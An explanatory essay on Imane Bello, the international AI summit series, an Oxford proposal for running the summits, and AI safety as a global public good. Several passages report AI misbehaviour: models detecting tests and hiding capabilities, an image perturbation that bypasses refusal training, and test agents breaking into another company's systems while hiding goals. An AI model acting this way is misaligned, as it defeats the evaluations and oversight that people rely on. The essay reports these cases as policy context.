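# Imane Bello on the international AI summits and AI safety as a global public good

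## Imane Bello and the AI summits before Paris

Imane Bello, who goes by Ima, is a French specialist in AI policy and a former lawyer. Since 2024 she has led the work on the international AI summits at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The summits bring together governments, with companies and researchers also attending. The first was held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, followed by Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Geneva will host the next in 2027. Bello wrote or co-wrote four documents on the summits and AI safety. Two come from Oxford: a memo on how governments should run the summits, and a paper on AI safety as a global public good, meaning something that benefits people worldwide, that nobody can be excluded from, and that one party's use does not diminish. The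 other two are FLI's recommendations for the Paris and New Delhi summits.

### From legal counsel to summit lead

Bello studied at Sciences Po Paris, Nancy II and the Free University of Berlin, according to SCAI's *Ima BELLO* (2025), a biography that the Singapore Conference on AI published. Her bachelor's degrees cover law, political science and the social sciences, and her master's, from Sciences Po, is in global governance. She also holds the Paris Bar Exam Certificate. Before FLI she worked as a legal and policy counsel on AI, advising machine-learning companies, NGOs and others on governance, risk management, ethics and human rights. As Bello recalled in *Paris AI Safety Breakfast #1* (2024), the transcript of an event she hosted, she used to be a lawyer specialising in human rights and new technologies. (She brought it up to assure the audience that she knew data protection law and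 would not spam them.)

Bello's job title at FLI has changed several times. In May 2024 she was AI Safety Summit Representative, given as "Représentante pour le Sommet sur la sécurité de l'IA" on the cover of her *Déclaration à l’approche du sommet de Séoul sur la sécurité de l’IA* (2024). An undated staff biography, Future of Life Institute's *Imane Bello (Ima)*, lists her as AI Safety Summit Lead. The French government named its meeting the AI *Action* Summit, and by November 2024 she was AI Action Summit Lead, the title on the cover of her *FLI Interim Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2024). In January 2025 she signed an article as Head of Summits. By April 2025 she was Multilateral Engagement Lead, which is still her title in the staff directory, Future of Life Institute's *Our people*.

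Her employer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is an advocacy organisation founded in 2014. It organised the 2017 conference that drew up the Asilomar AI principles, an early set of rules, and it claims a large share of the credit for getting general-purpose models into the EU's AI Act. According to Future of Life Institute's *Past volunteers*, it opposes AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, including through concentration of power, and believes that companies are developing the most capable systems unsafely and without accountability. FLI was involved in the summits before Bello took over that work. For the Bletchley summit, it drafted a declaration for governments to sign, an agenda and a roadmap for afterwards, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Summits*.

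### What a summit can do

AI summits cannot make law, and they have no founding treaty or permanent staff. A government volunteers to host, decides whom to invite and tries to have a result to announce by the last day. The result can be a declaration signed by governments, a public commitment by companies, a scientific report commissioned jointly by several states, or a new national body that a government could have announced at home but held back for the summit.

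In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, the Oxford memo that Bello co-wrote, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) give three reasons for what they regard as the summits' early success. First, the summits were the only forum dedicated to advanced AI, which the memo defines as systems that match or exceed the most capable ones now available (governments also say "frontier AI"). Second, they recurred, so a promise made at one summit was due at the next. Third, the presence of heads of state pushed companies to take safety more seriously, which gave their internal safety teams more influence.

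The second reason is easy to check, because companies in Seoul did accept a deadline in Paris. The third is harder to check, and Velasco and colleagues assert it without much evidence. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo. Two of the memo's authors worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company had made promises in Seoul, and another, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the report commissioned at Bletchley. People this close to the summits are well placed to know whether a safety team gained influence, but they are also the most likely to think their summit mattered.

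The summits have become less frequent. FLI once described them as "bi-annual" meetings, and the gap between Bletchley and Seoul was a little over six months. The next gap was almost nine months, and the one after that was a full year.

### Bletchley and Seoul

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which placed no obligations on them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who attended the summit, thought the text was very strong because governments acknowledged in it that AI could cause catastrophe and that work on safety was urgent. He was also impressed that the British had assembled such a group in a few months, since a summit on that scale usually takes years.

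The second result was a plan for testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Action Summit* (2025), the British government helps to test advanced models before and after their release, looking for ways they could undermine national security and safety or harm society. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests models and studies their risks. At an event two weeks later, recorded by Brookings (2023), a Washington think tank, a British speaker said that the two institutes would complement each other and confirmed that Korea would hold a summit in six months and France in a year. China signed the declaration but took no part in the smaller second-day session that produced the testing plan, so Bello was mistaken when she later told her Paris audience that China had joined the commitment on testing before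 release.

The third was the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science chaired by Bengio. According to Bengio's slides, the interim version involved 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. It was ready for Seoul in May 2024, and the full version came out in January 2025, by which time the number of experts had grown to about 100. The report sorts the dangers into malicious use (biological weapons, deepfakes, scams), malfunction (unsafe products, bias, loss of control) and systemic risks. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Bengio concludes in the slides that the timeline is uncertain and that dangerous AI could come soon.

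The Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, also produced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen developers from the Americas, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Samsung among them. The developers pledged to have people attack their models in search of dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit. Such a framework is supposed to name thresholds at which the risk from a system becomes intolerable unless the company acts to reduce it.

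All of this was voluntary. One World Trust's *The AI Safety Summit Process* argues that without robust enforcement, safety can lose out to economic and technological progress when they conflict. Even checking compliance was left to outsiders. After the deadline passed in February 2025, a civil society group released a tracker of who had kept the promise. A public promise with a deadline at least makes such tracking possible, and that may be about as much as a summit without legal powers can add.

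At the Seoul summit, the US Department of Commerce released a plan for cooperation among safety institutes. The institutes met in San Francisco that November and adopted a mission statement covering research, testing, guidance and the sharing of information and tools.

### A coordinator for the safety institutes

FLI had asked for something close to this, and a bit more. On 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit opened, it published *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit* (2024), which lists Bello as author and contact. Most of the requests are broad: priority for safety research, international cooperation, credible outside evaluation of advanced models, and common frameworks to prepare for the French summit. Two are more demanding. FLI wanted "compatible binding guardrails", but the summit produced voluntary ones. Its key recommendation was that the safety institutes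 formalise their cooperation and appoint a coordinator, which could "pave the way for an international agency on AI" of the kind the UN Secretary-General had called for.

FLI gave this idea two sentences in the statement and did not say who would appoint the coordinator, who would pay, or what the coordinator could do if an institute refused to share a result. FLI's reasoning seems to be that institutes in different countries were about to build much the same tests separately. If they developed evaluations, data sets and risk thresholds together, as FLI also asked, an institute in Tokyo could rely on a finding from London, and developers could not seek out the most lenient institute. Someone would have to keep this cooperation going between summits. Appointing a coordinator would not require a treaty, and it would be easier to turn an office that already does useful work into an agency than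 to create one from nothing.

The last step is the weakest. A technical network depends on trust among bodies that mostly want the same thing, while an agency with authority over AI developers would need governments to give up some control, and a good network does not make them more willing to do so. Events so far fit this doubt. The institutes had their network within six months. At the UN, the General Assembly settled in August 2025 on the terms for a scientific panel and a "global dialogue" on AI governance (Future of Life Institute, 2026), but neither is an agency that could regulate anyone.

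### Breakfasts in Paris

As France prepared to host the third summit, Bello started the Paris AI Safety Breakfasts, a series of public conversations for experts and interested amateurs, held at nine in the morning. She published video of her interviews with the guests but kept the audience's questions off camera so that people would speak freely. Russell was the first guest, in late July 2024. Charlotte Stix, an AI governance specialist, spoke that autumn about model evaluations and deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

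Bello asked Russell which recent advances mattered most, what would follow if AI systems could plan and act on their own over long periods, what AI would do for cyberattackers, and what the ideal outcome of the French summit would be. She framed her questions carefully, saying of cyberattacks, for example, that there were early signs that AI could help find vulnerabilities but no strong evidence yet that it could fully automate complex operations. That assessment was fair in July 2024 but out of date by November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic disclosed an attack in which, by its account, AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

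Russell's answers were in tension with the programme FLI had put forward in May. Safety institutes test models, but Russell told the room that testing does not work as a way of ensuring safety. He argued that nobody understands how these systems produce their behaviour, so nobody can reliably stop them from behaving badly. His group had made 20 or 30 invisible changes to a picture of the Eiffel Tower and found that a model shown the altered picture would answer questions it had been trained to refuse. A system that can plan can also work out that it is being tested, for example by checking whether it really has an internet connection, and hide what it can do. Russell wanted developers to offer mathematical guarantees, as engineers do for buildings. He also wanted governments to draw red lines that would bar systems from copying themselves, breaking into other computers or advising terrorists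 on biological weapons. A company that could not guarantee compliance would have to wait until it could.

Safety institutes are still useful, because a test can reveal a danger, such as a model helping with a bioweapon, even if it can never prove that there is none. But this limits what a coordinator could achieve, since institutes that share a flawed test will miss the same dangers. By February 2026 the Future of Life Institute was itself warning that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

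Russell also said that industry had been working hard to turn the French summit away from safety and towards public investment in AI. Bello was more diplomatic in her introduction. She called the French vision extremely ambitious and listed safety as one part of it, alongside themes such as the workplace and AI for human well-being.

Alongside the breakfasts, she wrote a free bilingual newsletter on the summit. She planned to publish it twice a month, and its directory entry on Reletter, *AI Action Summit Newsletter*, lists seven issues. FLI also co-hosted a symposium on AI safety at Sorbonne University in 2024, where Bengio gave a keynote and Bello helped moderate a panel that included Benjamin Prud'homme and Nicolas Miailhe. Bengio, Prud'homme and Miailhe were among her co-authors on the Oxford memo in January 2025.

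### How far the documents speak for her

Bello stated her own opinions most clearly in a short signed article in *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), ten days before the Paris summit. She called the progress of the newest models a "worrying acceleration" and wrote that it created systemic risks requiring urgent, coordinated international action. She described the Seoul commitments as a non-binding minimum standard. She expected four announcements in Paris: a foundation to give developing countries open-source AI tools, 35 projects to demonstrate current AI in fields such as health care, an agreement on AI's environmental impact, and the finished scientific report. She did not remark that only the report deals with the systemic risks she had opened with.

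Bello's role varies across the four main documents. The memo has 30 authors in three ranks, and she is one of the 21 "secondary co-authors", the lowest rank. According to a note in the memo, authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation. She is one of 16 authors of the paper on global public goods, which has a similar note. Hers is the only name on the covers of the two sets of FLI recommendations, where she is listed as lead and contact. But the opening letters are written on behalf of the institute, and Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who run FLI, signed them. The recommendations are evidence of what she was prepared to put to governments on her employer's behalf.

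Bello put her name to both the memo and the Paris recommendations within about a month, in two different capacities. Both support regular summits, hosts chosen well ahead, and a two-track structure that separates the governance of advanced AI from wider public-interest uses. These shared positions are safer evidence of her own view than those found in only one of the documents.

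## The 2025 Oxford proposal for running the AI summits

Velasco and colleagues published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, although the cover is dated January. They wrote it for government decision-makers and call it a practical guide rather than academic research. Henry de Zoete, one of the four lead authors, had led the work on Bletchley as the British prime minister's adviser on AI, and he had co-led Britain's negotiations for Seoul.

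The Oxford proposal argued that the early summits had worked, but that nobody had designed the series to last and each host could change the focus of the summits. The host chose the guests and the agenda, and the focus tended to follow its national priorities. Bletchley and Seoul had 28 participants on the ministers' day, while France expected more than 90 countries and added themes such as culture and the future of work. The first hosts also knew a good deal about AI safety, and later ones might not.

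### Two tracks

Velasco and colleagues assumed that the summits would stay centred on advanced AI, and they compared three possible scopes. The narrowest, building on Bletchley, covers only the governance and safety of advanced AI. It concentrates effort on the gravest risks, but governments that hope to gain from AI may find it too negative. A wider scope, with Seoul as its precedent, adds the opportunities these systems offer, such as faster scientific discovery. The widest, which France had adopted, also includes AI issues that have little to do with the most capable systems, such as misinformation in general. The authors feared that this would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into arguments over social media.

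They proposed a two-track structure, which is closest to the middle option. Track 1 covers the governance of advanced AI and is for a core group of countries, with the leading AI companies present. Track 2 covers uses of AI in the public interest and is open to many more countries. Any political declaration should come from Track 1. A host that cares most about health care or jobs can therefore focus on them in Track 2 without displacing safety.

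The boundary between the tracks is not firm. In some passages Track 2 covers only what advanced AI can do for the public, and in others it covers "broader public interest issues" of the host's choosing, which is roughly the French option. This may do little harm as long as the declarations stay in Track 1. The authors also concede that the split could be artificial. A model that speeds up drug discovery might also help someone design a pathogen, and participants in the two tracks would then be discussing the same system separately.

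### Five design choices and a sixth

A fixed hosting rotation, as in the G7, is predictable, but a country's turn can come when it is not ready. Bidding, as for the UN climate conferences, finds a host with money and commitment, which favours rich countries. Rotation among regions spreads the job more widely, though regions differ in their capacity to host. Joint hosting, as in Seoul, shares the cost but risks deadlock. The memo combines regional rotation with bidding. The summit would move from region to region, Track 1 countries in the region would bid, and the core group would choose the host two years ahead. This would keep the competition, stop one region from winning every time, and give the host time to prepare.

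*Secretariat.* If the host does everything, records go missing and each new team starts again. A permanent independent office would fix that, but it costs money and would probably sit inside an existing organisation, whose membership would matter. China, for example, does not belong to the OECD. Velasco and colleagues prefer a small core team that stays on from one summit to the next, with each host adding its own staff. The team could keep records, follow up on promises and grow if its workload did. Usually, states sign a treaty first, the treaty creates a secretariat and the secretariat convenes the meetings. This proposal reverses that order. They do not settle who would pay.

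The host could continue to decide who attends, a fixed group of members could meet on its own, a core group could invite guests, or every country could attend. The two tracks combine a fixed core with wide attendance. The Bletchley summit had already used a similar format, with a smaller group of leaders meeting on the second day.

The proposal considers four ways to set the agenda: leaving it to the host, running parallel workstreams, having three successive hosts plan together (as EU presidencies do, over 18 months) and creating a steering committee. It combines elements of most of them. The previous, current and next hosts would form a troika to hand on work. A committee of Track 1 members would maintain a multi-year roadmap and set the Track 1 agenda, and the host would set the Track 2 agenda. This is meant to provide continuity while keeping the prestige that makes a head of government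 want to host.

Yet hosts "retain final authority over their summit's deliverables". A host with no interest in safety could accept the roadmap, hold the Track 1 session and publish nothing from it. The proposal's diagnosis began with hosts changing the subject, and their authority over deliverables still lets them do so. I think this would be hard to avoid, because a government that pays for a summit will want the final say over what it produces.

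The memo proposes an annual summit with an interim meeting, where ministers and technical experts from the core group would review progress and discuss an interim scientific report. Summits every six months strain the hosts and leave little time to carry out earlier promises, but a year is a long gap given how fast AI develops.

The sixth recommendation is regular contact with the UN, for legitimacy, and with the network of AI safety institutes, for technical knowledge. In practice this means coordinating calendars and sharing information. The proposal warns against relying too heavily on the network, because China is outside it and might feel excluded. It also calls on governments to name the next three hosts and start on the secretariat within six months, and to settle the membership and the troika within a year.

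### Who belongs in the core group

The memo offers four criteria for Track 1: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of the most capable systems, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or emerging regulation. On that basis Velasco and colleagues suggest 16 possible members:

- **Europe:** the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom
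- **Asia and the Pacific:** Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea
- **North America:** Canada and the United States
- **Middle East:** the United Arab Emirates

The criteria are joined by "and/or" and have no weights or thresholds, so they could justify quite different lists of countries. The list here omits every country in Africa and Latin America, including Kenya, which belonged to the safety institutes' network. Since only Track 1 members could host, the regional rotation would never reach Africa or Latin America. The authors mention geographical diversity as a possible factor early on but leave it out of the final criteria.

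The text is also inconsistent about the companies' role. The summary proposes adding the leading AI developers to Track 1, or giving them observer status if only countries can be members. A later passage gives them observer status without mentioning membership. The table of recommendations includes both countries and companies in a group that meets for "decision-making". This matters because companies that were full members would help decide on rules for their own products. Observer status fits the rest of the plan better, because only countries choose the hosts and the Track 1 agenda, and companies can make promises without having a vote, as 16 did in Seoul.

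The proposal acknowledges that critics could question Track 1's legitimacy and see it as "a small club of rich countries" deciding for everyone else. It responds that small groups reach agreements that large ones water down, and that other countries already have the UN and similar bodies for wider AI questions. Those countries could also attend Track 2, and periodic review of the criteria would give them a way into Track 1. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026), published as New Delhi prepared for perhaps a quarter of a million visitors, supports the point about small groups, arguing that smaller and regional gatherings have better prospects.

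A small group makes sense when an agreement needs only the states that can restrain AI developers. A country with no such companies adds little by promising to control them, but its people may still suffer if a model helps someone start an epidemic or attack a bank. Track 2 would give that country's government a hearing on the benefits of AI, while Track 1 would decide which dangers were acceptable. Countries that complain of being excluded could then attend, but they would still lack power over that decision.

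In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) report that the New Delhi summit put civil society sessions on the main programme but kept civil society out on the day the prime minister spoke. They found little connection between those sessions and the official outcomes. They work for organisations that want more influence for such groups, and the parallel with the memo's two tracks is loose because campaigners are not governments. Still, Track 2 would need some way to affect Track 1. The memo could have reserved Track 1 seats for unrepresented regions, or required the core group to answer objections from Track 2 before adopting a declaration.

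### How the series has run since

Governments have built almost none of this. In March 2026, Hickok and colleagues found no secretariat, coordinating body, multi-year agenda or transparent process for choosing hosts.

In practice, Switzerland became the 2027 host by volunteering, without a vote by a core group. The Swiss Federal Council's press release *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), published in June of that year, announced that the government wanted to host and would work with India on the preparations. The Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) followed in January, when the funding was secured and the final decision was left to the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reported that President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Geneva would be next. The formal notice was 16 months, but counting from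 the first announcement, it was almost exactly the two years that the memo wanted.

The 2028 host is less certain. The Emirati state news agency, in Aletihad's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026), announced that the United Arab Emirates would co-chair Geneva and host the 2028 summit. Hickok and colleagues described this as unconfirmed. According to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), Swiss officials at a workshop in May would say only that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest. If the Emirates do host, the summits will have alternated between Europe and Asia from the start, though no rule requires it.

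Under the memo's rules, only the 16 possible Track 1 members could bid to host, so Switzerland could not have hosted, even though it attended Bletchley. Yet the memo also favours neutral venues, because the major AI powers are more likely to attend. Neutrality is a large part of what Switzerland offers as a host. In ThePrint's *Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights* (2026), an official said the name "Geneva AI Summit" reflected neutrality. Parmelin urged smaller nations to organise so that a few big powers would not control the technology, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*.

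One could add Switzerland to the list because of its universities. It would be simpler to let any country bid and have Track 1 choose, but the host keeps final authority over the results, so a country outside the core group could then have that authority over what the group had negotiated. The memo's plan would have to drop either the host's final authority or the rule that only members host. Dropping the membership rule seems easier if the core group could approve its own declaration.

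The host still sets the agenda. India built its summit around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", according to Asia Society's *AI for All* (2026). Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes how events outside the main programme became more established venues for people working on AI safety and ethics. The Oxford plan would have made safety part of the meetings where governments take decisions, but the summ series was moving it away from them.

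Switzerland has chosen its own theme too. In February its ambassador Thomas Schneider said in *From New Delhi to Geneva* (2026) that the focus was still open and that Geneva would build on all four earlier summits. By August the government had settled on "Bridging Innovation and Trust", with two priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy, safe use. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to coordinate the work. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence on the agenda. The Swiss administration is handling the preparation, so there is no shared team to continue the work afterwards.

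A loose version of the troika exists. India worked with Switzerland before handing over, and Swiss President Guy Parmelin was still calling India a key partner in October 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026). The Emirates may become the third member. They have no common roadmap that would oblige any of them to continue another's work.

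The meetings between summits have also differed from the plan. In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), the memo's home institute, held an official preparatory event in New Delhi. Indian officials, Stuart Russell, staff from the British safety institute, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft attended. The event was close to the technical half of the proposed interim meeting, but no ministers from a core group were there to review promises. Switzerland has opened its own series of preparatory events, "Road to Geneva", to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. One of them, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), was a one-day conference on how countries such as Switzerland can cope with depending on American and Chinese AI.

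### The UN moves in

The memo proposed that the summits serve as a quicker, more specialised partner to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was still being planned at the time. The Dialogue and the UN's scientific panel are now both operating.

Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the summits' own scientific report, and the journalist Maria Ressa lead the panel of 40 experts. Its preliminary report covers seven areas, including security, the economy, human rights and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is far broader than Track 1, but the panel's first brief on a single theme, in September 2026, was on Track 1's subject. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI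 Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can reliably control AI agents, and that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do.

The first Dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries. A Swiss minister announced there that the Geneva summit would be held on 21 and 22 June 2027, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. The second Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the summit. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the Dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also seek governments' agreement on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed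 into a UN review in September 2027. The panel has to present its findings at every Dialogue.

The UN now has several features that the memo proposed for the summits, including a regular meeting and a scientific body that must report to it. It also has a stronger claim to legitimacy, since every member state can take part. Its weakness is focus, and the first co-chairs recorded that governments still disagreed about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance. There is still no forum devoted to advanced AI, but the summits themselves have drifted away from that role. Governments can also question the companies outside the summits. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council in September 2026 (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

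The summits may keep the advantage that the United States will still sign declarations there. President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week. Yet his government had endorsed the New Delhi declaration, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reads this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing formal structures. If so, a secretariat and membership rules could drive away the country that matters most. Velasco and colleagues had warned that too much structure might destroy the political will behind the summits, which is partly why they wanted the secretariat to start small.

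Swiss officials told the May workshop that they also wanted to give the series more continuity without duplicating the UN's work. The Geneva summit will at least run alongside AI for Good, the annual conference of the UN's telecommunications agency, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. In late November 2026, the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey (2026) wrote in *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* that the summit must produce more than a nice group photo.

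## AI safety as a global public good

The memo on the summits assumes that governments have a reason to cooperate on AI safety. A second Oxford paper, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), explores that reason. Published on 11 March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, it considers whether the economic theory of public goods fits AI safety and where the theory might mislead. Bello and her co-authors, most of whom work at universities and think tanks in Britain, China, the United States and elsewhere, propose a research agenda but recommend no policy, and they express considerable doubt about their own framework.

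### Four kinds of good

Economists sort goods by two tests. A good is rivalrous if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. Blomquist and colleagues give international examples of the four kinds that result:

| | Somebody can keep others out | Nobody can keep others out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: an oil reserve that crosses a border | Common good: ocean fish stocks, Antarctic resources |
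| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease, a low risk of world war |

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) traces the theory of public goods to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1954 and gives street lighting and national defence as the usual examples within a single country.

Markets supply too little of a public good because whoever provides it pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes this argument about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Once a benchmark is public, any laboratory can use it without limiting another's use, and regulators and customers rely on the results without paying for them. The problem gets worse as models improve, because the questions have to get harder while the builder's share of the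 benefit stays small.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies probably do too little exploratory work on AI safety, because it has high upfront costs and produces findings that competitors can use.

### Free-riding among states

A national government can tax everyone in the country to pay for street lighting. No government can tax the whole world to pay for AI safety, so states, like companies, are tempted to benefit from it without contributing.

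Suppose four states can each spend 10 on safety research, and each state's research is worth 4 to all four, including the one that paid. Every 10 spent then creates 16 of value. If all four pay, each receives 16 and has 6 left after its costs. If none pay, each has 0. If three pay, they have 2 left each, while the free-rider has 12.

Whatever the others do, a state's own payment costs it 10 and brings it 4, so it is always better off by 6 if it keeps its money. If all four keep their money, each ends up with 0, whereas each would have gained 6 if all had paid. More generally, if each of *n* states can pay *c* for research that is worth *b* to every state, the same problem arises whenever *b* is less than *c* but *nb* is more than *c*. Adding more states increases the research's total value but gives no state more reason to pay for it.

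The trap disappears if one state gains more than 10 from its own research. A country with a large AI industry to protect might gain 12. It would fund the research even if nobody else did and come out 2 ahead, while the other three received 4 each for nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might supply AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. The world would then get whatever safety the great power needed. They also warn that great powers acting separately could push one another into a race.

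*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes a race from free-riding. A free-rider saves money, whereas a rival in a race uses that money to get ahead. If the free-rider in the example spent its 10 on military AI that cost each of the others 3, the payers' gain of 2 would become a loss of 1. Blomquist and colleagues also describe the fear that a rival will get ahead, but they treat it as part of the same incentive problem as free-riding. A subsidy can cure free-riding, but a state that fears a race needs a way to check what its rival is doing.

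### A safe world and the tools that make it safe

If no AI system starts a pandemic or escapes human control, everyone benefits, and no government could exclude its neighbours from that benefit. But a company can keep a testing method secret, and a chip running one safety experiment cannot run another at the same time. Blomquist and colleagues therefore distinguish the good, a world safe from AI harms, from the tools that supply it, such as research, tests, standards and computing power. In their comparison with climate change, the good is a stable climate and an agreement to cut emissions is a tool.

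Most of the paper's argument depends on this distinction, because it explains how AI safety can be a public good even though AI companies patent, sell or hide much of their safety work. In the same way, a manufacturer can patent a vaccine and charge for every dose, and the end of the disease still benefits people who never bought one.

The paper does not always keep to the distinction between goods and tools. One passage defines AI safety as "measures and mechanisms" for preventing harm, which makes it a set of tools. The paper also leaves open whether scientific knowledge is a good in its own right or a tool. Either answer is defensible, since it is hard to stop people from using a published finding, and one person's use leaves no less for others.

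Whether AI safety is a global public good depends on the harm being prevented. The paper's idea of safety covers biased algorithms and breaches of privacy as well as catastrophes. A government can protect its citizens from a biased hiring program with a domestic law, and its neighbours gain little from that. It cannot protect them in the same way from a pathogen that spreads from abroad. The global public good framing therefore fits the severe risks that dominated the Bletchley and Seoul summits much better than it fits the paper's full list of harms.

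### Four statements from 2024

Blomquist and colleagues see growing recognition of the idea in four texts from 2024. They read each one as treating something different as the public good.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) came out of a meeting in Venice that September, part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell. They reasoned that the risks are global, so governments must recognise AI safety as a global public good and keep it "distinct from broader geostrategic competition". They also wanted better ways for states to verify one another's safety claims, which is what the fear of a race calls for, and funds to pay for the research. (Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, prints a version in which the funds would grow to a third of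 AI research and development. Another copy has only "a significant fraction".)

The signatories of the Venice statement called AI safety a global public good and presented protocols as a way to achieve it. The Oxford paper's summary instead applies the term to the safety protocols and verification methods. The paper's own distinction between the good and its tools describes the statement better.

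Two weeks later, 21 researchers and policy experts signed *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) after a meeting at the UN. Blomquist and colleagues interpret the public good in the declaration as scientific knowledge. That reading fits most of the text, which calls for open research and wide participation, but the term appears in a heading about "fostering AI as a global public good". AI itself fits the term poorly because a developer can charge for a model or withhold it, and a government can restrict exports, as the paper notes of American policy in January 2025.

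Chinese government and academic institutions had released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Blomquist and colleagues say it treats the ability to govern AI as the public good, because countries can learn from one another's rules, as they did in aviation and nuclear safety. They find the broadest use of the term "global public good" in *Governing AI for Humanity*, by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI, which they say applies it to scientific knowledge, standards, institutions and the infrastructure for developing AI. However, the one sentence they quote from that report uses the term only for pooled scientific knowledge.

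These four texts are weaker evidence that the idea is spreading than they would be if independent groups had written them, because some of the same people were involved. Robert Trager, one of the Oxford authors, signed the Venice statement, and another, Brian Tse, signed the Manhattan Declaration. Kai Jia and Jing Zhao appear to have co-written the Chinese report. Bengio signed both the Venice and Manhattan texts.

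### Combined effort, weakest link, single best shot

Who should pay for a public good depends on how the contributions combine. Suppose three states make efforts of 9, 6 and 1.

If the efforts add up, the world gets 16 units, and an extra unit helps equally wherever it comes from. Blomquist and colleagues cite the rules on aerosol chemicals, which needed both the countries that made the chemicals and those that used them, and put the joint development of standards for assessing AI safety in the same category.

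In the weakest-link case, global protection is only as good as the lowest effort by any state. The paper compares this to disease surveillance, since an outbreak can start in any country that isn't watching for it. The AI equivalent is basic monitoring and safety capacity wherever anyone develops or deploys AI. If one state makes an effort of 9 and the weakest makes an effort of 1, everyone's protection is 1. Doubling the stronger state's effort would change nothing, while helping the weakest state reach 3 would triple everyone's protection. Rich countries would therefore have a selfish reason to pay for regulators in poor ones.

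With a single-best-shot good, the world gets 9, the largest contribution, because one breakthrough serves everybody. The paper suggests that techniques for making models more robust may be goods of this kind, as may formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified. For such goods, it makes sense to concentrate money on the teams most likely to succeed.

I would class safety standards as a weakest-link good. Blomquist and colleagues themselves worry that developers will move to countries with lighter rules, and if developers can do that, the laxest country sets the level of protection for everyone. Breakthroughs have a similar problem after the discovery, because a method protects people only where developers use it. A small core group like the memo's Track 1 could fund a breakthrough, but it leaves out many of the countries that might be weak links.

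The paper also suggests building up from national and regional rules, as happened with nuclear power, aviation and food. Accidents such as the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States drove much of that progress. It warns that the chance to correct mistakes may shrink or vanish once advanced AI systems are in use. If so, governments cannot count on learning from accidents with AI.

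### Objections

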